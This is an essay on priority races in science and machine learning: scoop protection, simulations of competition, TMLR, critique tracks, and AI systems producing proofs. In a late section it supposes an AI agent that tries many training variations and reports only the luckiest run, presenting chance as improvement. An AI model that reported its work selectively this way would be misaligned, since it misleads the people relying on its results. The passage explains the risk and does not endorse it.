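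The policy saved a finished paper, but it could not have made Corn's team more careful, because Corn learned of it only after the work was done. Scoop protection can change how scientists work only if it influences them while they are still deciding whether to run another experiment. The two men also wrote their account for the journal whose policy they were praising.

Corn worried that the policy could reward laboratories that start on a problem only after seeing someone else's result. "Research is always easier once you already know the answer," he said. He thought the time limit dealt with this by favouring studies that were nearly complete. Six months is a reasonable limit in a field like structural biology, where teams typically take more than a year just to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure.

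PLOS has described its experience only in general terms. In a blog post also titled *The importance of being second*, it called the editors' experience "exemplary" and the scooped studies thorough and of high quality, but did not report how many papers the journal had received or accepted under the policy. The *eLife* editorial and EMBO's announcements give no figures either.

### A guessing game

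Scoop protection is based on the idea that competition to be first makes people settle for less evidence. Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested this with students at Arizona State University in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed and approved the plan before the researchers collected the data.

Players saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was more common. They could turn over one tile per second before guessing. Turning over more tiles made a correct guess more likely but left less time for other grids. If the first seven tiles showed six yellow and one blue, for example, yellow would be the right answer about 88% of the time, assuming that each hidden tile was equally likely to be either colour. A correct guess earned a point, worth 15 cents,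 and a wrong one lost a point.

Some of the students played alone for 20 minutes. Others competed against the recorded performance of an earlier player who had played alone. If the earlier player had guessed a grid correctly and faster, the new player neither gained nor lost anything on it. Otherwise the usual scoring applied.

Suppose the player has a probability *p* of guessing correctly and the rival has a probability *q*. The expected scores are:

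guessing first: 2*p* − 1

guessing second: (1 − *q*) × (2*p* − 1)

A player who turns over enough tiles to be 90% sure can expect 0.8 points by guessing first, but only 0.12 if a rival who is right 85% of the time has already guessed. Guessing before the rival with a 75% chance of being right would be better than guessing second, with an expected score of 0.5.

Tiokhin and Derex found that players with a rival did hurry. In the final sample of 260 students, they turned over about 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than players without a rival and were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. In another version, players had to solve an arithmetic problem before turning over each tile, so they could also beat a rival by working faster. Players with a rival solved the problems at the same speed as those without one, but they turned over about 3.1 fewer tiles and were again about 7 points less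 likely to guess correctly. The experiment therefore found no evidence that competition makes people work harder, although earlier experiments with simpler tasks had.

The game never paid players for a correct answer that came second, so it tested the effect of racing but not of scoop protection. Players also competed against recordings of people who had been under no pressure, whereas in a real race both teams can hurry. Real scientists can also drop a problem, choose one with fewer rivals, or slow down because a mistake now would spoil later work. On the other hand, players lost as much for a wrong guess as they earned for a right one. Tiokhin and Derex point out that scientists seldom lose so much for a false finding, so the temptation to rush may be greater in real research than in the game.

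### A simulated population of scientists

Two years later, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, tested scoop protection itself in a simulation. The simulated scientists differ in their sample sizes, meaning how much data they collect before publishing. One generation works roughly like this:

1. Each scientist starts with a habitual sample size and chooses a question to study.
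2. Setting up the study takes some time, and collecting data takes more. A larger sample gives the study more statistical power but leaves more time for someone else to publish first.
3. The scientist publishes the result and receives a reward. It is smaller if others have already published on the question, and it can also depend on whether the result is positive or negative.
4. The scientist moves on to another question.
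5. At the end, the scientists with the largest total rewards are the likeliest to have their sample size copied by the next generation.

In the simulation, well-rewarded habits spread without any scientist deciding to do worse work, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of careless laboratories. Here, though, scientists can also lose credit to a faster rival.

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the simulation, shows why small samples win. A careful and a hasty scientist both look for real effects of the same size. Each study takes 20 days to set up and one day per subject. The careful scientist tests 60 subjects per study and detects the effect 80% of the time. The hasty one tests 20 and detects it 37% of the time. In 2,400 working days, the careful scientist can complete 30 studies and the hasty one 60. A positive result earns one point and a negative result none, except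 where noted in the table. In a race, a hasty study starts on the same day as each careful one.

| Rules | Careful scientist's points | Hasty scientist's points |
|---|---|---|
| No race | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| Race, second paper earns nothing | 15.1 | 22.2 |
| Race, second paper earns half | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Race, second paper earns 90% | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| Race, second paper earns nothing, set-up takes 140 days | 6.0 | 5.6 |
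| No race, set-up takes 5 days | 29.5 | 35.5 |
| No race, negative results earn as much as positive ones | 30.0 | 60.0 |

The careful scientist does slightly better than the hasty one when there is no race. In a race, the hasty scientist publishes first 37% of the time, so the careful scientist's total falls to 30 × 0.8 × 0.63, or 15.1. The next generation would mostly copy the hasty scientist. Once most people tested 20 subjects, someone who tested 15 could beat them. Sample sizes would keep falling until scientists lost more from missed results than they gained from the time saved.

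### What the simulation found about reforms

Tiokhin and colleagues found that rewarding priority pushed the population towards smaller samples, which made published findings less reliable and the average study less informative. Giving more credit for second results, as scoop protection is meant to do, weakened this effect. In the example, the second paper has to earn about 80% as much credit as the first before the careful scientist catches up, but in the earlier illustration based on protein structures, a half share undid well over half of the damage.

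Higher start-up costs also helped. If every study takes a long time to set up, running many small ones saves little time, which is why the careful scientist wins in the row with a 140-day set-up. Tiokhin and colleagues say that reforms such as registered reports and preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a plan before collecting data, raise these costs. They also warn that faster journal decisions, which reformers usually want, could do harm. If authors spend less time on each paper beyond the research itself, small quick studies become more attractive, as in the row with a five-day set-up. They infer this from their results on start-up costs and competition.

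In the simulation, large rewards for negative results led to smaller samples, which surprised the researchers. The last row of the table shows an extreme case. Many reformers want journals to reward negative results as much as positive ones, so that studies that find nothing still get published. But a small study often misses a real effect, and if the resulting negative paper is rewarded as much as a positive one, its author has little reason to collect more data. In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a blog post about the paper, Tiokhin explains that this happens because the reward for a publication does not depend on the study's power. A journal that published negative results only from large studies would avoid the problem.

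That assumption affects the other results too. If editors turned away studies with small samples, hasty scientists would lose much of their advantage, with or without scoop protection. *PLOS Biology* relaxes its novelty test but also requires depth. The simulation also assumes that scientists copy the sample sizes of successful people, so it would be less relevant to a field in which funders or ethics committees set sample sizes.

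Tiokhin and his colleagues first submitted the paper to *PLOS Biology*, after one of its editors had expressed interest. One reviewer wrote that none of the results were surprising given how the model was built, and called the main ones "a bit inevitable". That is fair of the finding that racing to publish leads to smaller samples, since in the model larger samples take longer and slower scientists lose, but less so of the result on negative findings. The simulation can show that the argument for scoop protection is consistent and which conditions it depends on. It can't show how large the effect is in a real field.

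Scoop protection also reduced the number of questions studied in the simulation. Tiokhin told Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science* that it is "no panacea", because some scientists keep working on a question after several others have published on it. He added that small studies can remain tempting even with protection when new projects take few resources to start.

### What nobody has measured

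Hill and Stein come closest to testing the journals' policies, but their protein data end in 2017, before *PLOS Biology* announced its rule. They mention the policies only as an apparent response to concerns about rushing. They did find that scooped papers lost few citations when they appeared in the same journal as the winning papers, so a scooped team that gets into a good journal may avoid most of the citation loss. But the scooped papers that leading journals accepted may have been unusually strong, and the policy might not help an average one as much.

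Researchers could use later deposits in the Protein Data Bank to check whether teams scooped before submission were more likely to publish in PLOS journals after 2018 or 2020 than before. It would be harder to tell whether protection improved the structures, because the archive does not record which journal a team was aiming for while it worked, and a team aiming for *Science* would have as much reason to hurry as before. Teams would also have to know about the promise and believe it, and biologists already expect to lose far more from being scooped than they do.

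Six months of protection may also be too short for the teams that lose the most, which finish about eight months behind the winner and would need the editors to make an exception.

### What would differ in machine learning

Vale and Hyman, in *Point of View*, divide priority into disclosure, when a scientist releases a discovery to the world, and validation, when other scientists judge whether it is correct and important. In biology, a journal paper has traditionally done both. In machine learning, authors can disclose a result on arXiv within days, while a conference may take months or years to validate it. Scoop protection affects only the decision to publish the second paper, not the attention the first preprint has already received, so teams would still have a reason to post quickly even if every conference adopted the policy.

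When the preprint organisation ASAPbio asked Paul Ginsparg, who helped launch arXiv, whether scooping was an obstacle to preprints in physics, he replied that it "can't happen", because researchers accept arXiv's date stamps as claims of priority. A date stamp can establish who was first, but in machine learning the first group has not always received the most attention. Baidu and UCLA had the earliest captioning preprint and still got less attention than Google.

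Protection would also be less effective for experiments that are quick to set up. A small test on a public dataset may need only a few days of set-up, which puts it close to the five-day row in the table. In that row the hasty scientist wins even without a race, so full credit for the second paper would not remove the incentive to rush. By contrast, training a large model from scratch may take months to set up, so skipping a week of careful testing afterwards saves only a small share of the total time.

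The closest machine learning equivalent of the simulation's sample size is probably the number of datasets, baselines and repeated training runs behind a claim. A laboratory with enough computers can run many of these at once, so the main cost of being careful is money. A small university group has to run them one after another, which takes longer, so scoop protection would probably help it more.

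The main objection to adopting PLOS's six-month window at machine learning conferences, whose own windows are two or three months, is the risk of copying. Few biologists could see a rival's paper and finish a matching study from scratch within six months, but a machine learning team could rebuild a simple method in weeks. EMBO's rule is harder to abuse because protection starts when the team makes its own work public. But in machine learning, a rival's preprint is usually what scoops a team, so the rule would protect only the team that posted first. To protect an honest second team for as long as PLOS does, a conference would need some evidence that the team started independently. In structural biology, the date on which a team collected its X-ray data provides this. A machine learning team could offer dated code or training logs, although these would be easier to fake.

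## Machine learning proposals: review without a novelty test, and a track for corrections

A machine learning conference that adopted scoop protection would have to decide whether each second team had worked independently. A journal can avoid that decision by dropping the novelty test. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which has never had one, opened in March 2022 (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, *TMLR is now accepting submissions*, 2022). Other researchers want conferences to reward people who find mistakes in published papers, or to replace deadlines with year-round review.

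### The two questions TMLR asks

Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether a paper supports its claims with accurate and convincing evidence, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in its findings. The paper must also explain those findings clearly.

The question about evidence matters more. When a paper claims more than its evidence supports, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. Claiming less takes no extra time, so this rule suits a team in a hurry. A flag-planting paper that claimed a general solution after tests on only indoor photographs would have to narrow the claim or supply the evidence.

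TMLR reviewers who are unsure whether a paper would interest readers should assume that it would. They may not reject a paper because its method is not "novel enough" or does not beat the best published score, but the paper still has to teach readers something. In TMLR's example, reviewers could reject a class report that reruns a published experiment and offers no general lesson, but could accept a systematic study of how well the published method holds up elsewhere.

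This would help the careful team in the earlier example, whose rival's preprint counted as concurrent work in March but as prior work in May. TMLR's reviewers would ask the same two questions in either month, and the team's outdoor tests and baselines would let them answer yes to both. A team that had only duplicated its rival's small experiment might still be rejected.

TMLR judges importance separately, by giving some accepted papers a "Featured" or "Outstanding" certification. Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, give these figures:

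| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per month | About 100 | About 150 |
| Papers published | 550 | 908 |
| Accepted, of papers that reviewers assessed | 66% | 69% |
| Accepted, counting withdrawn papers and those rejected without review | 50% | 51% |
| Median days to a decision (conference-length papers) | 91 | 97 |
| Reviewers | 2,098 | 2,026 |
| Reproducibility certifications | 8 | 22 |

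TMLR's overall acceptance rate is about twice that of the leading conferences, though the comparison is rough because authors choose which papers to send where. TMLR was faster than NeurIPS, which took 126 days in 2024.

Much of the burden falls on reviewers. TMLR published 65% more papers in 2024 than in 2023 with slightly fewer reviewers, and its editors often complained that they could not find responsive reviewers. If everyone had met the deadlines, decisions would have taken 60 to 70 days. Readers also have to do more of the sorting themselves when a journal accepts most of the papers it reviews.

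AI could make both problems worse. Raffel (2026) found in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that a coding agent could produce a plausible submission after a few hours on a machine with graphics processors (GPUs). TMLR expects papers written with little or no human involvement to fail its second question, at least with current AI systems, but someone still has to read them to judge that.

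TMLR changes how reviewers judge the second paper but, like scoop protection, does nothing about the attention that the first preprint has already received. Its figures show that a journal without a novelty test can attract many papers and decide on them quickly, but not whether researchers test their methods more carefully for TMLR than they would for a conference.

### Similar arguments in computer vision

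At CVPR in 2020, Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley and a co-author of its 2014 captioning paper, told the conference's magazine, CVPR Daily, that the field was publishing more papers with fewer ideas in them. He proposed that it "remove the absolute requirement for novelty" and give researchers more credit for repeating an existing idea "with an important twist". He thought the present system pushed authors to make simple work look complicated.

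Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, had described the same pressure. When Zachary Lipton was a new PhD student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. Lipton and Steinhardt also cite a study of language models which found that a series of gains credited to new network designs came from better tuning, and that an older design, hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

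Darrell did not want to abandon novelty completely. He thought that papers had become better written and more rigorously tested. This is one experienced researcher's view, but it counts against the idea that competition has made vision papers steadily worse. He also hoped that giving credit for replication would slow the growth in publications. TMLR has grown rapidly, which gives little support to that hope, though some of its papers would otherwise have gone to conferences.

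In *Negative Results in Computer Vision*, Ali Borji (2017), then at the University of Central Florida, argued that vision researchers seldom repeat each other's work because a successful replication may bore the reviewer and a failed one may make the reviewer suspect a mistake by the researcher. He wanted the field to publish well-documented negative results, meaning experiments or models that did not work as expected. Without them, surveys of the literature are biased and other teams repeat the same failures. One of his examples was the captioning baseline that copied sentences from similar photographs.

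The main objection is that researchers already have too many papers to read. Borji responded by distinguishing a negative result from no result. An experiment with too few participants or faulty measurements shows nothing, and a paper reporting that a network failed because its developers stopped training it too soon is not useful. The distinction also matters for the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues, in which large rewards for negative results encouraged small, uninformative studies.

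A published negative result can be wrong, but other researchers can check it. Greene and Wolfe reported that they could not tell from a person's eye movements what task the person was doing, which contradicted a well-known finding by Alfred Yarbus. Borji's group repeated the experiment with more data and more settings and concluded that Yarbus had been right.

If researchers could publish careful failures, they would have less reason to present them as successes and would lose less time on ideas that did not work. But reviewers would have to tell careful failures from careless ones, which takes more effort than looking for the best score. Borji offered arguments and examples but no data on how researchers would respond.

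### The Refutations and Critiques track

In 2017, Yoav Goldberg had only a blog on which to publish his criticism of the MILA preprint. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote the next year that machine learning conferences should make room for critical writing. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford and 13 co-authors proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track for such work at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS published their position paper that year in a track for opinion papers.

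The *Position* paper starts from the fact that conferences have no good way to correct a paper they have accepted. A journal can retract a paper or attach a correction, but a conference generally leaves that to the authors, who rarely withdraw anything. Better reviewing seems unlikely to solve the problem, because NeurIPS reviewers have only a few weeks and the conference received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, a roughly tenfold increase in less than a decade.

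Mistakes therefore circulate for years. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. In another case, a researcher found that a new training method had looked good only because its developers had tuned the standard method badly. He described the problem on Twitter but never wrote a paper, because he thought the field would not value one. The online journal *Distill* did publish a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, but the critique received 2% as many citations as the original.

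Reviewers in the new track would judge a critique by four standards:

- **Correct and rigorous:** other people can check the evidence.
- **Substantive:** it concerns the paper's central claims or methods, not minor details.
- **Constructive:** it improves the record and discusses the research, not the researchers.
- **Significant:** the criticised work is influential, and the critique changes what the field believes.

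The criticised authors would take part in reviewing the critique, and the conference would link it to the original paper. Double-blind review might not be possible when the evidence includes public exchanges between the two sides. The proposal follows the example of the datasets and benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created in 2021 after finding that its ordinary reviewing gave researchers too little reason to work on datasets and benchmarks.

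Reviewers would reject a submission that complained only about who deserved credit, so the track would not help a scooped team that wanted recognition unless the team could show that the first paper was wrong. The rule would nearly exclude one of the proposal's own examples, Francesco Orabona's objection that the main contribution of a prize-winning ICML paper was already eight years old.

### A critique of an award-winning method

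*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), a sample submission, examines min-p, a method for choosing the next word when a language model writes. Min-p, from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2025), discards every word that is less than a set fraction as likely as the top candidate. If the fraction is 0.1 and the likeliest word has a probability of 0.5, min-p drops words below 0.05. If the likeliest word has a probability of only 0.1, the cut-off falls to 0.01, so min-p keeps more options when no word is very likely. Top-p, an established alternative, keeps the likeliest words until their probabilities add up to a fixed total.

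ICLR 2025 selected the min-p paper, which had the 18th highest review score, for an oral presentation. In the paper, Nguyen and colleagues reported that people rated text generated with min-p higher than text generated with top-p in every setting. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the raters had also scored basic sampling, which discards no tokens. Nguyen and colleagues had left out those scores, a third of the total, without disclosing it.

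Schaeffer and colleagues then compared min-p with both rivals on quality and diversity at three temperatures, in 12 tests. Min-p was significantly better in five. But each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and if the 12 were independent, the chance of at least one would be 46%. Only one result remained significant after the usual correction, which divides the 5% by 12. Nguyen and colleagues had reached a different conclusion by pooling all the settings into a single test, including a condition in which a poorly chosen setting had lowered top-p's scores.

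The critics also reran a benchmark of school mathematics problems on 18 versions of language models, trying the same number of settings for each method. The choice of method made little difference for 15 models, and top-p did better on the other three. The min-p team pointed out that the critics had used the wrong prompt format for most of the models, copied from the team's own notebook. With the right format, the results were nearly the same, except that min-p now did better on two models.

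The paper had also claimed that more than 50,000 software projects used min-p, and a reviewer and the area chair cited this figure as evidence of its impact. Schaeffer explains in a 2025 blog post, also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, that the count came from searching GitHub for "min-p". Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the figure, added the missing scores and ran a new human study, which the critics say also shows no advantage for min-p. Schaeffer objects that they made these changes after review had ended, so no reviewer checked them.

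The critique shows that the paper had not established its main claim. It is weaker evidence that min-p has no advantage, because correcting for 12 tests can hide a small but real advantage. It also doesn't show that Nguyen and colleagues were racing anybody to publish. Their paper resembles the text GAN papers of 2017, in which uneven tuning and a favourable choice of test made a new method look better than it was.

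### Who would write the critiques

Checking one paper took about 6,000 GPU hours for the benchmark tests alone. The project began after a Stanford PhD student spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to suspect that he could make any of the methods win by choosing which results to show. Schaeffer writes that questioning published work "carries a high cost with almost no personal upside". Early in his career he could not reproduce some prominent research in neuroscience and AI, and his adviser removed him from the lab. After he published a refutation, more than a dozen people told him privately that they had failed too.

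A conference publication would reward critics but do less to discourage a team from rushing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hasty paper gets 100 citations, that a critique would reduce that by 40, and that critics examine one hasty paper in 20. The expected loss is two citations. Structural biologists who lose a race get about 21 fewer citations for every 100 the winner gets. If hurrying made the difference between first and second, critics would have to catch more than half of all hasty papers to cancel that advantage.

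The *Position* paper answers three objections. Some critics already publish at the main conferences, and one such paper won an award, but its authors say that reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticised. A track might attract petty or hostile submissions, which the four standards and the authors' right of reply are meant to prevent. Critiques can also be wrong, and the critics of one defence against adversarial images had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. The proposal recommends strict review, with several rounds if needed.

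The proposal also admits that it relies on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on critiques, and that each anecdote probably has another side. Its authors were the critics in three of its five main examples of flawed or contested research, so they know those cases well but are not neutral judges of how common such problems are.

No large machine learning conference appears to have created the proposed track for corrections by December 2026. NeurIPS, which opens on 6 December, has come closest. According to its *MLRC 2026* (2026), the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is now one of the conference's official tracks, partly because researchers get little credit for studies that are not novel. The challenge began at ICLR in 2018 and gives failures to reproduce a result the same weight as confirmations.

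NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment. Authors must first get their paper accepted by TMLR, and it appears in TMLR's proceedings, not the conference's. Submissions must concern papers published at leading venues since 2025, so a critique like Goldberg's, which addressed a preprint, would not qualify. Nor would an argument about a misleading interpretation that made no attempt to reproduce or extend the results.

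### Review before the conference

Yoshua Bengio, the founder of MILA, wanted to remove conference deadlines. According to Synced (2020), he blamed a publish-or-perish culture that sacrifices depth for speed. With a deadline about every two months, authors rush out papers they have not properly checked. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, written after many years of helping to run NeurIPS and ICLR, he argued that arXiv already spreads results quickly, so reviewing need not be rushed. He proposed that authors submit to a journal with a fast turnaround, and that conferences choose their talks from the papers it accepts. He expected the repeated exchanges between authors and reviewers in journal review to produce better papers.

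In *A modest proposal*, Zoubin Ghahramani had already suggested a journal with four deadlines a year and about 300 regular reviewers, paired with an annual conference that would draw mainly on the journal's papers. ACL Rolling Review now works somewhat like this in natural language processing, although each of its review cycles has its own deadline.

Journal review would also help a second team by letting it keep its original submission date while it revises its paper, instead of starting again at a later deadline. Bengio did not stress this benefit.

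But removing deadlines would probably not stop researchers from racing. Structural biologists submit to journals that accept papers all year, and they still rush their work on the most important proteins. A machine learning team would still want to reach arXiv before its rivals. Year-round submission would also remove the protection that a shared deadline gave the captioning teams in 2014, since a team that finished a week after the winner would submit when the winner's paper was already public. Year-round review works better for the second team if the journal also has no novelty test.

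TMLR offers that combination, and conferences have begun to use it. Authors can submit to TMLR all year, except during a break of about a month over the holidays. ICLR invited 75 TMLR papers to its 2025 conference. NeurIPS (2025) presented 34 journal papers, none of them from TMLR, and NeurIPS (2026) lists 88, of which 64 are from TMLR. That is still very few compared with the tens of thousands of ordinary submissions NeurIPS now receives. Authors can take Bengio's route, but most still work to conference deadlines, so we don't yet know whether his proposal would slow the field down.

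Lipton went further and proposed a one-year moratorium on papers, according to VentureBeat's *Why a slow movement for machine learning could be a good thing* (2020). ACL's experience suggests this would be difficult, because anyone who ignored the moratorium would gain an advantage over those who observed it.

### Would higher standards slow down good ideas?

In 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt considered the case for speed. Some readers of their drafts compared research to stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which estimates the best direction at each step from a small sample of the data. Many rough steps usually make faster progress than a few exact ones, and perhaps many quick, imperfect papers do too. The readers' example was AlexNet, the image network whose success in 2012 began the deep learning boom. Its developers combined several techniques without testing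 each one separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the experiments were so expensive, and the results so important, that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile.

Strict standards may also discourage unusual ideas, which are hard to support fully at first. In economics, where standards are high, a single paper can take years to publish. And the people who have new ideas don't have to be the ones who test them carefully.

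Lipton and Steinhardt partly accept all of this. They answer that their standards often require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing, and that authors who cannot meet them should share the idea anyway. They also point out that much of the work behind deep learning's success was careful study of how to train networks.

The captioning papers suggest that a few days can be enough for careful testing, since Google's team could have found its better beam size in that time. But how long testing takes depends on a team's computers. A laboratory with 64 GPUs could run the 6,000 GPU-hours of tests in the min-p critique in about four days, while one with four GPUs would need two months. If reviewers demanded that much testing from everyone, small laboratories would fall further behind in the race. TMLR's option of claiming less would protect them better, because a team that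 cannot run the tests can still publish what it has shown.

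## Priority races when AI systems do the research

A journal like TMLR can let a hurried team publish whatever it has shown, but someone still has to check what the team has shown. A computer can now do most of the checking for mathematical proofs, but machine learning papers mostly report experiments, which no program can check in the same way. AI systems can now produce both proofs and experiments in days, and racing affects the two differently.

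### Two proofs on one day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs by their AI models of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science. Leslie Valiant proposed it in the late 1970s as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

The conjecture concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a larger table, the permanent adds up one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column, and the determinant subtracts half of these products instead of adding them. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A standard shortcut finds the determinant in about 5,000 operations, but the fastest known method for the permanent takes roughly twice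 as long with each extra row and column.

VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size *n*. Anthropic proved that this number is at least exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*. This bound equals *n* raised to the power *c*(log *n*)^(1/3), which grows with *n* and eventually exceeds any fixed number.

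The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, compared the two releases:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time of release | First | 3 hours 47 minutes later |
| Named author | Claude, Anthropic | OpenAI, using an unnamed internal model |
| Length of paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Code for the proof checker Lean | 73,000 lines | 440,000 lines |
| Lower bound | exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) | exp(*c*(log *n*)^(5/4)) |

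Anthropic's bound is stronger, but OpenAI's paper, the second of the two, also covers calculations that only approximate the permanent, to any accuracy. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thought, from a first look, that the two proofs used similar techniques.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported the order of the releases and gave both bounds. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, called Anthropic's proof the most important result of the year in his field, "for now", and did not discuss OpenAI's. Neither post described the releases as a race or discussed who deserved the credit. Five days later Bill Gasarch, the blog's co-author, credited both companies.

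The only dispute that 新智元 reported was about dates. OpenAI wrote in its update log that it had obtained the result on 6 November, but it offered no evidence and left priority for mathematicians to decide. If the date is right, OpenAI held the proof for 17 days and released it within four hours of a rival. That looks like a reaction to the rival, although the company may have spent the time on the paper and the Lean code. It could have established the earlier date without revealing the proof by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file at the time, a short code that only that exact file can produce.

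### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model writes out a proof in full. A small program checks that every step follows from the ones before it and rejects any proof with a gap. In Hill and Stein's model of protein races, a scientist who stops early publishes a less accurate structure, whereas a team that stops early on a Lean proof has no checked proof to publish. Racing therefore can't produce a slightly wrong checked proof, which is why Aaronson considers these proofs better certified than an ordinary journal paper.

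OpenAI's much larger release of 6 October 2026 gives some idea of the difference. It contained 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language. OpenAI later retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence, because three papers chosen at random from the release would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

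Lean checks the theorem as it is written in code, so a person still has to confirm that the code states the same theorem as the paper. Four days after the October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet done this for the release's 372 problems. A paper can also contain results that its Lean code doesn't cover. OpenAI's code for VP ≠ VNP proves the result for exact calculations, but only the paper proves the extension to approximate ones.

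Lean also doesn't check whether anybody can follow the argument. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told her husband that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse* quotes her complaint that "The citations are often irrelevant and confusing". She spent weeks working through the proof with colleagues, then gave talks explaining it to other theorists.

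Henry Yuen had a similar reaction to an OpenAI proof that extended a theorem he published in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed that the proof was correct because of the Lean code, and was pleased that it started where his own paper had left off. But he found the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". A rush to beat a rival may not be the reason, since a company that releases hundreds of papers in one day has little time for any of them.

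The priority rule gives little credit to people who explain a result, and Darwin made much the same complaint about work on barnacles. Aaronson described two ways of handling this. OpenAI published its proofs as they were, which set off a race among mathematicians to explain them, in work he feared would be "barely-credited". An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for a faster solution to 3SUM, a well-known problem about finding three numbers that add up to zero. Anthropic invited and paid two researchers, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, to write up and announce the result. Readers got a paper by people who understood the result, but a private company chose who would write it.

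### A rumour can start a race

A proof checker doesn't remove the incentive to be first. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question with a million-dollar prize about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been working together on related problems for almost a year. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the two made a breakthrough on 15 August.

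OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Its agents found a solution in about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. Willison estimated that the agents' work on all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at public prices. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recorded that Buckmaster hurriedly published the pair's results on 8 September and that OpenAI announced its solution hours later.

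The two sides gave different accounts. OpenAI said it had offered to release the results together and recognise the pair's priority. Buckmaster said the company had also offered to let him write the paper on its result, but would not accept Alpöge, who worked for a competitor, as a co-author. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he asked whether the company had trained its model on them. OpenAI replied that nobody had looked at their work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It also said the proofs differed significantly.

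Conference rules on concurrent work don't account for rumours. ICML would treat two papers that came out a week apart as independent, and OpenAI says it had read nothing by the other team. But OpenAI started after hearing that somebody had succeeded, and it gave the rumours as one of its reasons, along with a jump in its internal model's performance. In structural biology, such a rumour does the first team little harm because a rival still needs months to grow a crystal. When a rival can finish in four days, a rumour is almost as dangerous as a preprint. Willison pointed to the same problem in computer security, where word of an unpatched flaw may be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

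Researchers can respond by keeping quiet, as structural biologists do, or by publishing sooner. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Computational complexity* lists an October 2026 article about three computer scientists who rushed out a result on the Unique Games Conjecture because of a rumoured AI proof.

### Experiments are harder to check

The main claim of a machine learning paper is usually that a method works better than others. Reviewers of a new method may have no independent result to compare it with. The proof checker Lean can't help them, because whether a method works depends on data and computers as well as logic.

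A program could confirm that the average in a table is correct, but not whether the researchers had tuned the baseline as carefully as their own method. Less careful tuning of baselines was the main fault in the text GAN papers.

A fast AI agent can produce a misleading paper without making up any numbers. Suppose it tries 20 variations on a training method, none of which helps, and scores vary by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 0.9 points above the baseline's true score. If the agent reports only that run, the paper will present a chance difference as an improvement, even though every figure in it is real. Retraining the best variation several times would expose this, but a team worried that a rival will publish first may skip that check.

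Experimental work still involves a trade-off between time and quality when an agent does it. But agents can run the repeats and extra baselines that people skip, so faster research could produce better-tested papers. That depends on whether the people directing the agents ask for these checks, and a race to publish first gives them a reason to ask for fewer.

### The falling cost of a flag

In 2023, Samuel Albanie, Liliane Momeni and João Henriques published an early satire of AI-driven priority races, *Large Language Models are Few-shot Publication Scoopers*. It proposed a "pip-to-the-post" algorithm that would use a language model to beat other people to famous discoveries. Its users would get the credit without the expense and career risk of doing the science.

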